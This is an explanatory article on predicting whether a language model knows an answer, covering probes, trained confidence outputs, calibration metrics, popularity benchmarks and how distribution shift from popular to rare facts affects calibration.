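# Predicting whether a language model knows an answer when questions move from popular to rare facts

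## What a knowledge predictor is and how it is scored

A knowledge predictor is a function that estimates whether a given language model will answer a given question correctly. Its output may be a probability, or just a score that is higher when the model is more likely to be right. Developers want these estimates because a language model can produce a fluent answer even when it hasn't learned the fact. A good estimate lets a system decide whether the model should answer, retrieve a document first, or abstain.

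*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models on about 16,000 birth-year questions, such as "In what year was Albert Einstein, the German physicist, born?" Mistral 7B Instruct, one of the smaller models, correctly answered 1879. For the same question about Yokozuna, the American wrestler, it answered 1972, but he was born in 1966.

Suppose someone builds a predictor from questions about people like Einstein, where the model is nearly always right, and applies it to people like Yokozuna, where the model is wrong far more often. The predictor may fail in two ways that a single score will not distinguish. It may still rank the questions the model will get right above those it will get wrong, but give the wrong probabilities, such as 90% for questions the model answers correctly only 30% of the time. Or it may have learned only to recognise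 famous names, which makes it of little use where no name is famous.

Popular (or head) entities score high on a stated popularity measure, such as Wikipedia page views, and rare (or tail) entities score low. Base accuracy is the share of questions in a set that the model answers correctly.

### A trained "I know" output

Most later work on training a model to predict its own success goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The researchers added a small extra output, called a value head, to a language model. The head converts the model's internal state at the last token of the question into a probability, P(IK), the "probability that I know". To get labels, the researchers had the model answer each question in TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, 30 times with random sampling. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the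 question entered the training data as 20 copies labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". Training therefore pushed the output towards the model's success rate on that question.

On trivia questions outside the training set, the largest version (52 billion parameters) separated known from unknown questions well, and its probabilities closely matched the observed frequencies. For an obscure question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

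But P(IK) might track how hard a question is in general rather than whether this particular model knows the answer. Kadavath and colleagues raised this worry and tested it on two 12-billion-parameter models pretrained on different data, using only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A answered correctly and 0.408 on those that only B answered correctly. Model B's averages were 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. Some of the signal is therefore specific to the model, but the difference is only about six percentage points. For this reason, later studies compare predictors with a question-only baseline, which uses the question but nothing from inside the model.

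### Probes and signals that need no training

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states, the activation vectors the model computes for each token at each layer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used about the simplest kind. They recorded the hidden state after each question and before any answer, then averaged the states separately for questions the model answered correctly and questions it got wrong. The difference between the two averages is a direction in activation space, and a new question's score is the position of its hidden state along that direction.

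The evaluation metric is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correctly answered question scores above a randomly chosen wrongly answered one. Chance level is 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Probes fitted on TriviaQA reached 0.68 to 0.83 on the birth-year questions, depending on the model, compared with 0.58 to 0.72 for a question-only baseline built on text embeddings. The scores seem to partly follow fame. For Mistral 7B, Einstein and Charles Darwin had the highest scores among the right answers. A. A. Milne also scored high, but the model got his birth year wrong by ten years. The film-maker David Keith scored low, although the model got his birth year right.

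Probes also differ in where they take the hidden state from. *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) used only the model's representation of the entity's name. *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe on the state just before the answer with one on the state at the answer's last token. On MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, the AUROC was 0.63 for the first probe and 0.83 for the second. The second probe can estimate whether the given answer is correct, whereas the first can only estimate whether the model is likely to succeed.

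Hidden states can also yield a score without any training. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) asked the model whether it could answer a question and measured the probability of "Yes" rather than "No" before the model generated anything. Their method, Internal Confidence, computes this probability at many layers and token positions and takes a weighted average, with the most weight on the last layer and the last token. On grade-school mathematics problems, it took 0.3 seconds per question, while methods that first generate an answer took about 10 to 180 seconds. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it still performs worse than those methods.

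Once a model has answered, the most direct signal is the probability it assigned to the answer, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, examined this signal in T5, BART and GPT-2 and found it badly calibrated. Asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, T5 gave the wrong answer "respiration" a probability that rounded to 1.00. Answer probability also depends on wording. In another example, the right answer had a probability of 0.04 when worded as "devoted" and 0.94 when worded as "dedicated".

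Measuring agreement among sampled answers avoids part of this problem. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled several answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and measured how widely they spread across the groups. A wide spread suggests that the model is making something up. The method targets arbitrary errors, so a model that gives the same wrong year every time will look certain. Papers also use terms differently. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), for example, P(IK) means consistency among samples, not a trained output.

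Finally, one can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This takes little compute and needs no access to the model's internals, but in the birth-year experiment the stated confidence ranked questions poorly, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.64.

### Fitted predictors and raw signals

The value head and the trained probes are fitted, meaning that they learn from examples labelled "right" or "wrong". Answer probability, agreement among samples, Internal Confidence and a percentage obtained by prompting are raw signals, which do not learn from such examples. A fitted method and a raw signal can have the same input. For example, a trained probe and Internal Confidence can use the same hidden states.

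Strictly speaking, only a fitted predictor can be "calibrated on popular questions". If a probe fitted on questions about famous people gives probabilities that are too high for obscure people, its calibration has failed to transfer. When a raw answer probability is too high for obscure people, the model is overconfident about them, but this is not a failure of transfer because the signal was never fitted to famous people.

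A raw signal becomes fitted when someone adjusts it using labelled data. Jiang and colleagues did this by temperature scaling, dividing the log probabilities of the candidate answers by a single number chosen on a development set and then renormalising. Choosing a cut-off for abstention on labelled questions is also fitting. Stated confidence can be raw or fitted. Lin and colleagues fitted it by fine-tuning GPT-3 to express calibrated uncertainty in words, as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts.

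A predictor can also produce a score that is not a probability. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a position on a line as their score, which can rank questions but cannot be overconfident until it is converted into a probability. Alkiek and colleagues made that conversion by fitting a logistic regression and then correcting its output with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve to a separate set of labelled questions.

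### Ranking and calibration in a ten-question example

Discrimination is the ability to rank questions by how likely the model is to answer them correctly. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, the model should get about 70% of questions right when their predicted probability is 70%. The invented figures below show how a predictor can do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

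| Question | Predicted probability | Right answers in 20 samples | Graded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 16 (0.80) | right |
| 2 | 0.90 | 14 (0.70) | right |
| 3 | 0.85 | 12 (0.60) | right |
| 4 | 0.80 | 6 (0.30) | wrong |
| 5 | 0.75 | 4 (0.20) | wrong |
| 6 | 0.70 | 3 (0.15) | wrong |
| 7 | 0.65 | 2 (0.10) | wrong |
| 8 | 0.60 | 2 (0.10) | wrong |
| 9 | 0.55 | 1 (0.05) | wrong |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0 (0.00) | wrong |

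Three right answers and seven wrong ones make 21 pairs, and the right answer has the higher prediction in all of them, so the AUROC is 1. Yet every prediction is higher than the model's success rate on that question, which is given in the third column. A single graded answer could not show that the prediction for a question is too high.

The signed calibration gap is the mean predicted probability minus base accuracy. A positive gap means overconfidence, and here the gap is 0.725 − 0.30 = +0.425. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) makes the same comparison for a probe with 52% mean confidence and 50.3% accuracy. A gap near zero is necessary for good calibration but not sufficient, because predictions too high on some questions can cancel predictions too low on others.

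Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents most of that cancelling. It sorts the predictions into bins, takes the absolute difference between mean prediction and accuracy in each bin, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by its share of the questions:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − mean prediction_b|

where n_b is the number of questions in bin b and n the total. With two bins of five questions, the upper bin has a mean prediction of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.60, and the lower bin has 0.60 and 0. The differences are 0.25 and 0.60, so the ECE is 0.425. It equals the signed gap because both bins err in the same direction. The choice of bins matters, especially in small samples: with one question per bin, the same predictions give an ECE of 0.485. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while Jiang and colleagues used bins of equal width, so the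 ECE figures in the two papers are not strictly comparable.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/n) × Σ (prediction − outcome)²

A lower score is better, and the score reflects both discrimination and calibration. The example scores 0.306, which is worse than the 0.25 from predicting 0.5 every time. Replacing each prediction with the success rate in the third column lowers the score to 0.047 and leaves the AUROC at 1. A predictor that outputs 0.30 for all ten questions has a signed gap of zero because its average is correct, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives every question the same prediction.

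Real experiments show similar splits between ranking and calibration. Chen and colleagues tested several raw signals on TriviaQA with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Internal Confidence ranked the questions best, with an AUROC of 0.719, but its ECE was 0.265. An unweighted average of the same "Yes" probabilities had a lower AUROC, 0.670, but a much better ECE, 0.035. Another signal, based on similarity between internal states, had an ECE of 0.020 but an AUROC of 0.510, barely above chance.

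Kadavath and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested a fitted predictor on new material. Trained on trivia alone, P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.928 on arithmetic, close to the 0.987 it reached when arithmetic was in the training data, but its Brier score was 0.194 instead of 0.042. When the task was to complete the last word of a passage, P(IK) was uniformly low, and both its AUROC (0.606) and its Brier score (0.431) were poor. Most of these transfer errors were underconfident, so a change of subject matter does not by itself raise the predicted probabilities.

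Brier scores can also mislead when base accuracy differs between groups of questions. If a model answers 5% of the questions in a group correctly, a predictor that always outputs 0.05 has a Brier score of 0.0475 on that group, which looks excellent even though the predictor cannot tell which questions the model will get right.

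## What makes a fact rare, and how accuracy falls

A simple fact connects a subject to an answer through a relation. "Albert Einstein was born in 1879" connects Einstein to 1879 through the relation "year of birth". Wikidata, the open database that accompanies Wikipedia, stores facts in this form, and several benchmarks of rare knowledge use questions made from its entries.

Four quantities affect how rare a fact is. Subject popularity is how well known the entity in the question is, and answer popularity is how well known the entity in the answer is. Pair frequency is the number of documents that mention both. Relation frequency is how common the relation between them is. Reference works give a birth year for almost everyone they cover but seldom record which primary school a person attended, so "primary school" is a rare, or tail, relation.

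Some papers use "relation popularity" to mean pair frequency, which is how often a particular subject and answer appear together. Others use it to mean how often the relation type occurs at all. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses the second sense, ranking relations by the number of facts in a database that use them. The two measures can differ widely. "Producer" is a common relation for films, but Walter Wanger was not credited as the producer of *The Cocoanuts*, a 1929 Marx Brothers film, so few documents are likely to mention him and the film together. In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022), GPT-3 incorrectly gave Florenz Ziegfeld as the film's producer.

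Of the four, pair frequency probably best reflects what a model has had the chance to learn. Mallen and colleagues cite Kandpal and colleagues (2022), who found that models answer more accurately when the question's entity and the answer's entity appear together more often in the training text. But calculating pair frequency requires the answer, so a predictor given only the question cannot use it. Mallen and colleagues therefore used only the subject and the relation.

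Answer popularity matters because a popular answer is easier to guess. Mallen and colleagues found that models often give the dominant answer when a relation has few possible ones, such as "red" for a colour. When the right answer is obscure, models can favour more famous wrong answers. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, tested this with multiple-choice questions, changing only the wrong options. When they replaced random wrong options with ones more popular than the right answer, accuracy fell from 65.1% to 58.7% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 62.8% to 55.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy did not fall for some smaller models (Llama 3 8B went from 44.9% to 45.5%), possibly because very famous options can be easy to rule out.

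Abdallah and colleagues put more weight on a correlation of −0.89, for one model, between answering correctly and choosing a popular option. That figure is less informative than it looks because the right answer in this condition is always the least popular option, so any wrong choice is a more popular one.

### Tail relations about famous people

The table below pairs each of two relations, one common and one tail, with a very famous person and a much less famous one. The ratings are illustrative.

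| | Year of birth (common relation) | Primary school (tail relation) |
|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | subject popularity high, pair frequency high | subject popularity high, pair frequency low |
| Yokozuna, the wrestler | subject popularity low, pair frequency low | subject popularity low, pair frequency very low |

Subject popularity separates the rows but not the columns. A predictor that relies on it will give both questions about Einstein the same high score, although the model has had far less opportunity to learn the second answer. That score is too high for the top right cell, where the subject is famous and only the relation makes the fact rare. The problem is smaller in the bottom row, where a low score is reasonable for both questions.

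Sun and colleagues recorded an error of this kind for GPT-4. Asked for the sister college of Trinity College, Oxford, the model answered Balliol, another Oxford college. The right answer is Churchill College, Cambridge.

Recognising an entity and knowing the details are therefore separate abilities, and Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, measured them separately. They note, for instance, that an album's artist is often better known than its record label. Their benchmark asks for a short overview of a randomly chosen entity that includes three specified facts. It first checks whether the response matches the entity's description and then checks the facts. Llama 3.1 8B failed the first check in 43.6% of the responses where it did not abstain, and its error rate on the facts was 52.5%. GPT-5 failed the first check in only 8.2%, but its error rate on the facts was still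 23.9%. (A fact that the response leaves out counts as an error, so not all of these are false statements.)

### Proxies for popularity

Nobody can directly measure how much a model has "seen" of an entity without its training data, so researchers use proxies.

| Proxy | What it counts | Main faults |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | how often people read about the subject | changes with the news; readers' interest may not match the amount of text written |
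| Wikipedia language editions | how many editions have an article on the subject | a two-line article counts as much as a long one |
| Wikidata statement count | how many facts the database holds on the subject | depends on how thoroughly volunteers have covered the topic |
| Document co-occurrence | how many documents mention subject and answer together | needs the training text and the answer; a document can mention both without stating the fact |

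Page views are easy to get for any entity with an article, but Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that the counts depend on when they are collected. A person who becomes famous after a model's training data ends will have many views but appear little in that data. Abdallah and colleagues used views from 2015 to 2024. Averaging over many years smooths out brief bursts of interest, but this range also includes views from after the older models were trained. Sun and colleagues avoided part of the problem by dropping entities too recent to have reliable counts, such as films released after 2020.

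The number of language editions should be steadier, since articles rarely disappear when interest fades. Statement counts are also steady, but Robertson and colleagues warn that Wikidata covers topics, cultures and languages unevenly and under-represents non-English entities. Someone who is well known in a country with few Wikidata contributors may therefore look obscure. Robertson and colleagues combined seven statistics, including page views, statement counts and article length, using weights learned from models' scores. They also added weights for entity type and relations. The resulting difficulty estimate had a rank correlation of −0.40 with scores on held-out validation questions, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

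Shared names make every proxy less reliable. Page views belong to one article, but the model gets only a name. GPT-3 answered "France" to "In what country is Pierre?", but the question meant the city in South Dakota. Adding context does not always help. GPT-4 attributed the novel *Choke*, "published in 1996", to Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a later novel with the same title, instead of Stuart Woods. Counting names in the training text is also unreliable, because a count for "Pierre" includes every Pierre. Separating them means linking each mention to the right entity across billions of words, which takes a lot of computation and is error-prone. Developers of models such as GPT-3 also have not released the training text.

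Abdallah and colleagues checked whether page views correspond to anything inside the models. They took 22 open models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and measured the log-probability that each model assigns to an entity's name when no question surrounds it, averaged over the name's L tokens:

familiarity = (1/L) × Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)

Across the models, the rank correlation between familiarity and page views ranged from 0.51 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.85 for the largest. The paper gives the mean as 0.70, although the 22 values it lists average 0.67.

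This supports page views as a rough measure of how familiar a name is, especially for larger models. It is weaker evidence about the entity itself, since an ordinary word that is also a film's title can have a high probability whether or not the model has learned about the film. It gives no evidence about tail relations, because the calculation includes neither a relation nor an answer.

### PopQA

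Mallen and colleagues built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, because existing question sets mostly covered well-known subjects. They took facts with 16 relation types from Wikidata and inserted each subject into a handwritten template, such as "Who was the director of [subject]?" A response counts as correct if it contains any answer that Wikidata lists for that subject and relation. They measured a subject's popularity by its monthly page views.

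Drawing facts uniformly would have produced almost nothing but obscure subjects, so the researchers favoured popular ones. They included a fact only if

f > exp(8R − 6)

where R is a random number between 0 and 1, and f is the frequency of the subject's names in an 800 MB sample of web text. Rearranging gives the chance of inclusion as (ln f + 6)/8, limited to values between 0 and 1. The chance therefore rises with the logarithm of the frequency. Once a relation had 2,000 facts, they stopped sampling it. A different rule would have given a different mix of popular and rare subjects, and so a different overall accuracy for the same model. The rule also favours subjects whose names are ordinary words, which may be one reason why PopQA includes a film called *Black* and a magazine called *Unknown*.

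GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly, and GPT-Neo 20B, the largest open GPT-Neo model, answered 25%. On the 4,000 least popular questions, they answered 19% and 16%, so most of GPT-3's advantage disappeared. Larger models did better mainly on subjects with more than 10,000 page views a month, so popularity predicted their success better than it did for smaller models. The correlation between log popularity and a correct answer was about 0.4 for GPT-3 but only about 0.1 for the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. Mallen and colleagues then used a popularity threshold to decide when a system should retrieve a document.

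The drop in accuracy varied by relation. For directors, accuracy rose steadily with popularity. For countries, it was high throughout, with no clear trend, because the country can often be guessed from the name. The same thing happened in EntityQuestions, another dataset built from Wikidata, where one question asks for the capital of the canton of Marseille-Belsunce, which is Marseille. A model can answer such questions correctly without having learned the fact, and a knowledge predictor trained on them will not distinguish guesses from remembered facts.

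### Head-to-Tail

Sun and colleagues sorted entities from most to least popular and added up their popularity scores from the top. The entities that make up the first third of the total are the head, those in the second third are the torso, and the rest are the tail. Suppose one film has 30 votes, two films have 15 votes each, and thirty films have one vote each. The total is 90, so the head contains one film, the torso two and the tail thirty.

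In practice the division was even more lopsided. Dividing the titles in the film database IMDb by votes put 767 in the head and about 7.5 million, or 99.94% of all titles, in the tail. In DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, the tail held only 83% of the entities. Sun and colleagues explain that counting votes or views produces a longer tail than counting the facts or works recorded for each entity, the method they used when they had no votes or views. A "tail" film and a "tail" DBpedia entity are therefore not equally rare.

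From these groups they generated 18,171 questions, split equally among head, torso and tail. They told the models to answer briefly and allowed "unsure" as an answer, so each response was right, wrong or missing. ChatGPT graded the responses and agreed with human judgement on 98% of a sample of 840. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

| Model and group | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of attempted questions |
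|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 37% |
| GPT-4, torso | 33.4% | 19.7% | 37% |
| GPT-4, tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 46% |
| Llama 2 70B, head | 16.2% | 30.3% | 65% |
| Llama 2 70B, torso | 13.2% | 33.0% | 71% |
| Llama 2 70B, tail | 6.1% | 38.6% | 86% |

GPT-4's accuracy halved between head and tail. It also gave fewer wrong answers in the tail, but only because it attempted fewer questions there, 35% compared with 64% in the head. When it did attempt a tail question, it was more likely to be wrong than on a head question. Llama 2 attempted nearly as many questions in the tail as in the head and got most of them wrong.

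The decline varied by subject. GPT-4's accuracy on films fell from 59.3% in the head to 55.0% in the torso and 10.9% in the tail. On books, it did slightly better in the torso than in the head. These models date from 2023, and newer ones may do much better, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

Sun and colleagues also sorted DBpedia's relations, which they call predicates, by how many facts use each one, and found no consistent link with accuracy. GPT-4 scored 42.9% on common relations and 36.8% on tail relations, but ChatGPT scored 18.6% on common relations and 22.3% on tail relations. There may still be a small effect, since 13 of the 16 models scored higher on the common relations. The largest difference was about six percentage points, while GPT-4's accuracy on DBpedia questions fell by 20 points between head and tail entities.

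This does not show that tail relations are nearly as easy as common ones. Sun and colleagues point out that the tail relations recorded in a database often belong to famous entities. The questions about tail relations therefore probably had better-known subjects on average, which would hide part of the difficulty. The comparison was also uneven, with 522 questions about common relations and 8,610 about tail relations. It did not measure pair frequency either, so we don't know whether the model had often seen each subject and answer together. A fairer test would compare common and tail relations for the same subjects, as in the table with Einstein and Yokozuna.

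### When the model chooses which facts to state

In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) prompted models to list every fact they could about an entity, rather than answer fixed questions. They compared each list with a reference collection made from the entity's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. They measured precision, the share of the model's statements that the collection supports, and recall, the share of the collection's facts that the model's list covers.

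To study popularity, they divided randomly chosen Wikipedia entities into three bands by number of Wikidata statements and took 200 from each. The lowest band, with fewer than 20 statements, contained 62% of the entities, and the highest, with at least 50, contained 5%. They had excluded entities with fewer than ten statements, so the lowest band leaves out the most obscure subjects.

| Model | Measure | Under 20 statements | 20–49 | 50 or more |
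|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | precision | 0.690 | 0.642 | 0.622 |
| GPT-5.4 | recall | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.472 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | precision | 0.374 | 0.428 | 0.480 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | recall | 0.354 | 0.368 | 0.472 |
| Llama 4 Scout | precision | 0.464 | 0.430 | 0.434 |
| Llama 4 Scout | recall | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.086 |

GPT-5.4 covered more of the known facts about the most popular entities (recall), but a smaller share of what it stated had support (precision). DeepSeek V3.2 improved on both measures, and Llama 4 Scout hardly changed. Each figure comes from 500 sampled facts, so differences of up to about six percentage points could easily be chance. GPT-5.4's precision fell by just under seven points, only slightly more than that, but the gains in recall for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 are much clearer.

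Precision can fall as knowledge grows because the model selects which facts to include. Suppose a model makes five statements about an obscure village, four of which are correct, and the reference collection has 20 facts about the village. Its precision is 0.80 and its recall is 0.20. The model then makes 50 statements about a capital city, 35 of which are correct, and the collection has 70 facts about the city. Its precision is 0.70 and its recall is 0.50. The model knows far more about the capital and would do better on fixed questions about it, but its output also includes more doubtful statements.

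The prompt encouraged this behaviour by telling the models that very popular subjects might have 50 to 100 facts or more and less popular ones perhaps 5 or 10. Giordano and Razniewski varied these numbers in a separate experiment. When the prompt suggested 5 to 10 facts for popular subjects and one for the others, GPT-5.4 had a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.21, compared with 0.55 and 0.26 with the usual numbers. Some of the fall in precision for popular subjects may therefore come from the instruction to give more facts about them.

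An unsupported statement is also not necessarily false. In the main experiment, which covered 20 models and used a different AI judge, the references contradicted only 7% of the sampled statements and were not enough to decide another 44%. This could lower measured precision for famous entities in particular, because a few documents contain only a small part of what people have written about them. It cannot be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek V3.2's precision rose under the same conditions.

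Models also differ in how readily they make claims about things they do not know. Giordano and Razniewski included 100 entities that do not exist, for which the right response is an empty list. GPT-5.4 returned claims for 22 of them and Llama 4 Scout for 91. DeepSeek V3.2 returned claims for 43, with an average of 45 claims for each. If it makes claims as readily about obscure real entities, that would help explain its low precision in the bottom band.

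Questions for a knowledge predictor need to come from a source other than the model's own list of facts. If researchers built a test from statements that GPT-5.4 volunteered, the model would appear to be right more often about obscure entities than about famous ones.

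## Why correct probabilities on popular facts can be wrong on rare ones

Suppose a predictor is calibrated on questions about popular entities, so the model correctly answers about 80% of the questions that the predictor scores at 0.80. Whether this also holds for questions about rare entities depends on how the two groups differ.

Let x be the information that the predictor receives about a question, such as a hidden state, and let s be the probability it outputs. Let y be 1 if the model answers correctly (a known question) and 0 if it does not (an unknown question). Write p for probabilities among popular questions and q for probabilities among rare ones. The joint probability of x and y can be factored in two ways:

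p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

This gives three kinds of change:

- Covariate shift: the mix of inputs changes, but the success rate for each input does not. q(x) ≠ p(x), while q(y | x) = p(y | x).
- Label shift: base accuracy changes, but the inputs keep their distribution among known questions and among unknown ones. q(y) ≠ p(y), while q(x | y) = p(x | y).
- Concept shift: the same score becomes stronger or weaker evidence that the model knows the answer. For some s, q(s | y = 1) / q(s | y = 0) ≠ p(s | y = 1) / p(s | y = 0).

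Researchers use "concept shift" in several senses. The definition here is the one that matters for a predictor's output.

### When only the mix of questions changes

A predictor that outputs the true success rate for every input stays correct under covariate shift, because the shift changes how often each input appears but not its success rate. But a predictor can be calibrated on popular questions without being correct for every input. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) points out that a predictor that always outputs the base rate is also calibrated.

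For example, suppose that half of the popular questions ask for a birth year, which the model gets right 90% of the time, and half ask for a record label, which it gets right 50% of the time. Predictor A outputs 0.90 for birth years and 0.50 for record labels. Predictor B outputs 0.70 for everything. Both are calibrated on the popular questions. Now suppose that only 10% of the rare questions ask for birth years and that the two success rates stay the same. The model's accuracy therefore falls from 70% to 54%. Predictor A's average prediction also falls to 0.54, but predictor B still outputs 0.70 and is overconfident by 16 percentage points.

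Most real predictors lie somewhere between A and B. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) illustrates the problem with synthetic data. A classifier that had learned the true relationship between inputs and labels would be calibrated on both the original and the shifted inputs, but one that has only approximated it may be miscalibrated on the shifted inputs even after being recalibrated on the original ones.

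Weighting can repair this. Each labelled popular question counts in proportion to how much more common its input is among rare questions:

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

In the example, birth-year questions get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and record-label questions a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The weighted accuracy on popular questions is then 54%, which is what predictor B should output. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) proves that weighting gives approximate calibration when the ratio is known, and still does in the limit of large samples when the ratio can be estimated well enough.

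The weights exist only where the two groups overlap. If a type of input never occurs among popular questions, p(x) is zero and no weight can make up for the missing examples. This is a serious limitation for popularity strata, because researchers define them so that no entity belongs to both. Relations occur in both strata, so weighting can adjust for a different mix of them, but researchers can't use it to learn how the model does on obscure people if all the labelled questions are about famous ones.

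### When only base accuracy changes

Under label shift, known questions have the same distribution of scores whether they are about popular or rare entities, and the same is true of unknown questions. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) prove this in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. The score s depends on y only through x, so if the distribution of x given y does not change, neither does the distribution of s given y.

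The predicted probabilities still need correcting. Let b be base accuracy on popular questions and b′ base accuracy on rare ones. Bayes' theorem gives the odds that the model knows the answer to a popular question with score s:

p(y = 1 | s) / p(y = 0 | s) = [p(s | y = 1) / p(s | y = 0)] × [b / (1 − b)]

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often known questions receive this score than unknown ones do. The second is the prior odds, meaning the odds before anyone looks at the score. For rare questions the likelihood ratio is the same, and only the prior odds change, to b′/(1 − b′). Dividing one equation by the other removes the likelihood ratio:

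new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

If base accuracy falls from 50% to 5%, the prior odds fall from 1 to 1/19. A stated probability of 0.80 means odds of 4, so the corrected odds are 4/19, a probability of 4/23, or about 0.17. The table gives the corrected values for a predictor calibrated at a base accuracy of 50%.

| Stated probability | Corrected, base accuracy 20% | Corrected, base accuracy 5% |
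|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

When the model answers 5% of questions correctly overall, its chance of being right on a particular question reaches 50% only at a stated probability of 0.95.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive the same correction for any number of classes and describe it as well known. It is familiar from medicine, where the share of patients with a disease varies by place and season. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia detector trained on X-rays when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January, it flags 5% of patients. Because pneumonia was very rare in its training data, the detector probably gives uncertain cases too low a probability, so the true share may be above 5%. A knowledge predictor trained on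 popular facts, where known questions are common, has the opposite problem on rare facts.

A fixed threshold has the same problem. Suppose a system answers a question only if the score is above a threshold that accepts 90% of known questions and 15% of unknown ones. The results below are for 2,000 questions in each stratum.

| | Popular, base accuracy 50% | Rare, base accuracy 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Known questions | 1,000 | 100 |
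| Unknown questions | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| Known questions accepted | 900 | 90 |
| Unknown questions accepted | 150 | 285 |
| Correct share of accepted answers | 86% | 24% |

The threshold separates known from unknown questions as well as before, but there are now 19 unknown questions for every known one. To keep 86% of the accepted answers correct, the system would have to accept known questions at 114 times the rate of unknown ones, instead of six times. A stricter threshold can raise that ratio, but it usually also rejects many questions the model could have answered.

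The AUROC stays the same, because it compares the scores of known and unknown questions, and neither group's score distribution has changed. Correcting the probabilities does not change it either, because multiplying all the odds in a stratum by the same number preserves their order. A developer who checks only the AUROC on rare questions would therefore miss that three-quarters of the accepted answers are now wrong.

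### When the same score means something different

The odds correction works only if base accuracy is the only thing that changes between popular and rare facts, and there are good reasons to doubt that it is.

Saerens and colleagues assume that the training examples were chosen by class and not by any property of the input, as when a medical study recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people. The equivalent here would be to take a set of popular questions and randomly delete known ones until only 5% of the remaining questions were known. Researchers instead group questions by the popularity of the entity, which is a property of the input, and accuracy falls as a consequence.

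Lipton and colleagues note that neither label shift nor covariate shift holds when an unobserved variable affects both the input and the label. The amount of training text about an entity is probably such a variable. More text makes the model more likely to know the answer, and it may also change the hidden state that the entity's name produces, whether or not the model knows this particular fact. Lipton and colleagues add that label shift can still be a good approximation, so its usefulness here depends on how far the data depart from it.

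The ROC curve plots the share of known questions accepted against the share of unknown questions accepted at every threshold, and the AUROC is the area under it. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, argued that the curve should not be expected to stay the same if the classes contain subclasses whose frequencies change at different rates. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, replied that this objection applies mainly to one of two general types of domain, and gave real cases of the other type, where the curve should stay the same.

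Known questions seem to include at least two groups, remembered answers and lucky guesses. Suppose that a remembered answer outscores a random unknown question 95% of the time, but a lucky guess does so only 50% of the time because it looks the same as an unlucky one. If 90% of the right answers about popular entities are remembered, the AUROC is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.905. If only 40% of the right answers about rare entities are remembered, it is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.68. These figures are invented, but they show how ranking can get worse even though the distribution of scores within each group stays the same.

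Unknown questions may change too, and the model may make different kinds of errors about rare entities than about famous ones. Suppose the cut-off in the threshold example accepts 30% of unknown rare questions instead of 15%. It then accepts 570 of them along with the 90 known ones, and the share of accepted questions that the model answers correctly falls from 24% to 14%.

In the extreme case, scores do not distinguish the rare questions a model can answer from those it can't, as could happen with a predictor that responds only to how famous a name sounds. Known and unknown questions then have the same distribution of scores, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the right probability for every rare question is the base accuracy of 0.05. The odds correction would turn a score of 0.80 into 0.17, more than three times too high. The correction can also give a probability that is too low. If obscure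 entities hardly ever produced high scores unless the model remembered the fact, the right probability for a score of 0.80 might be 0.50 or more.

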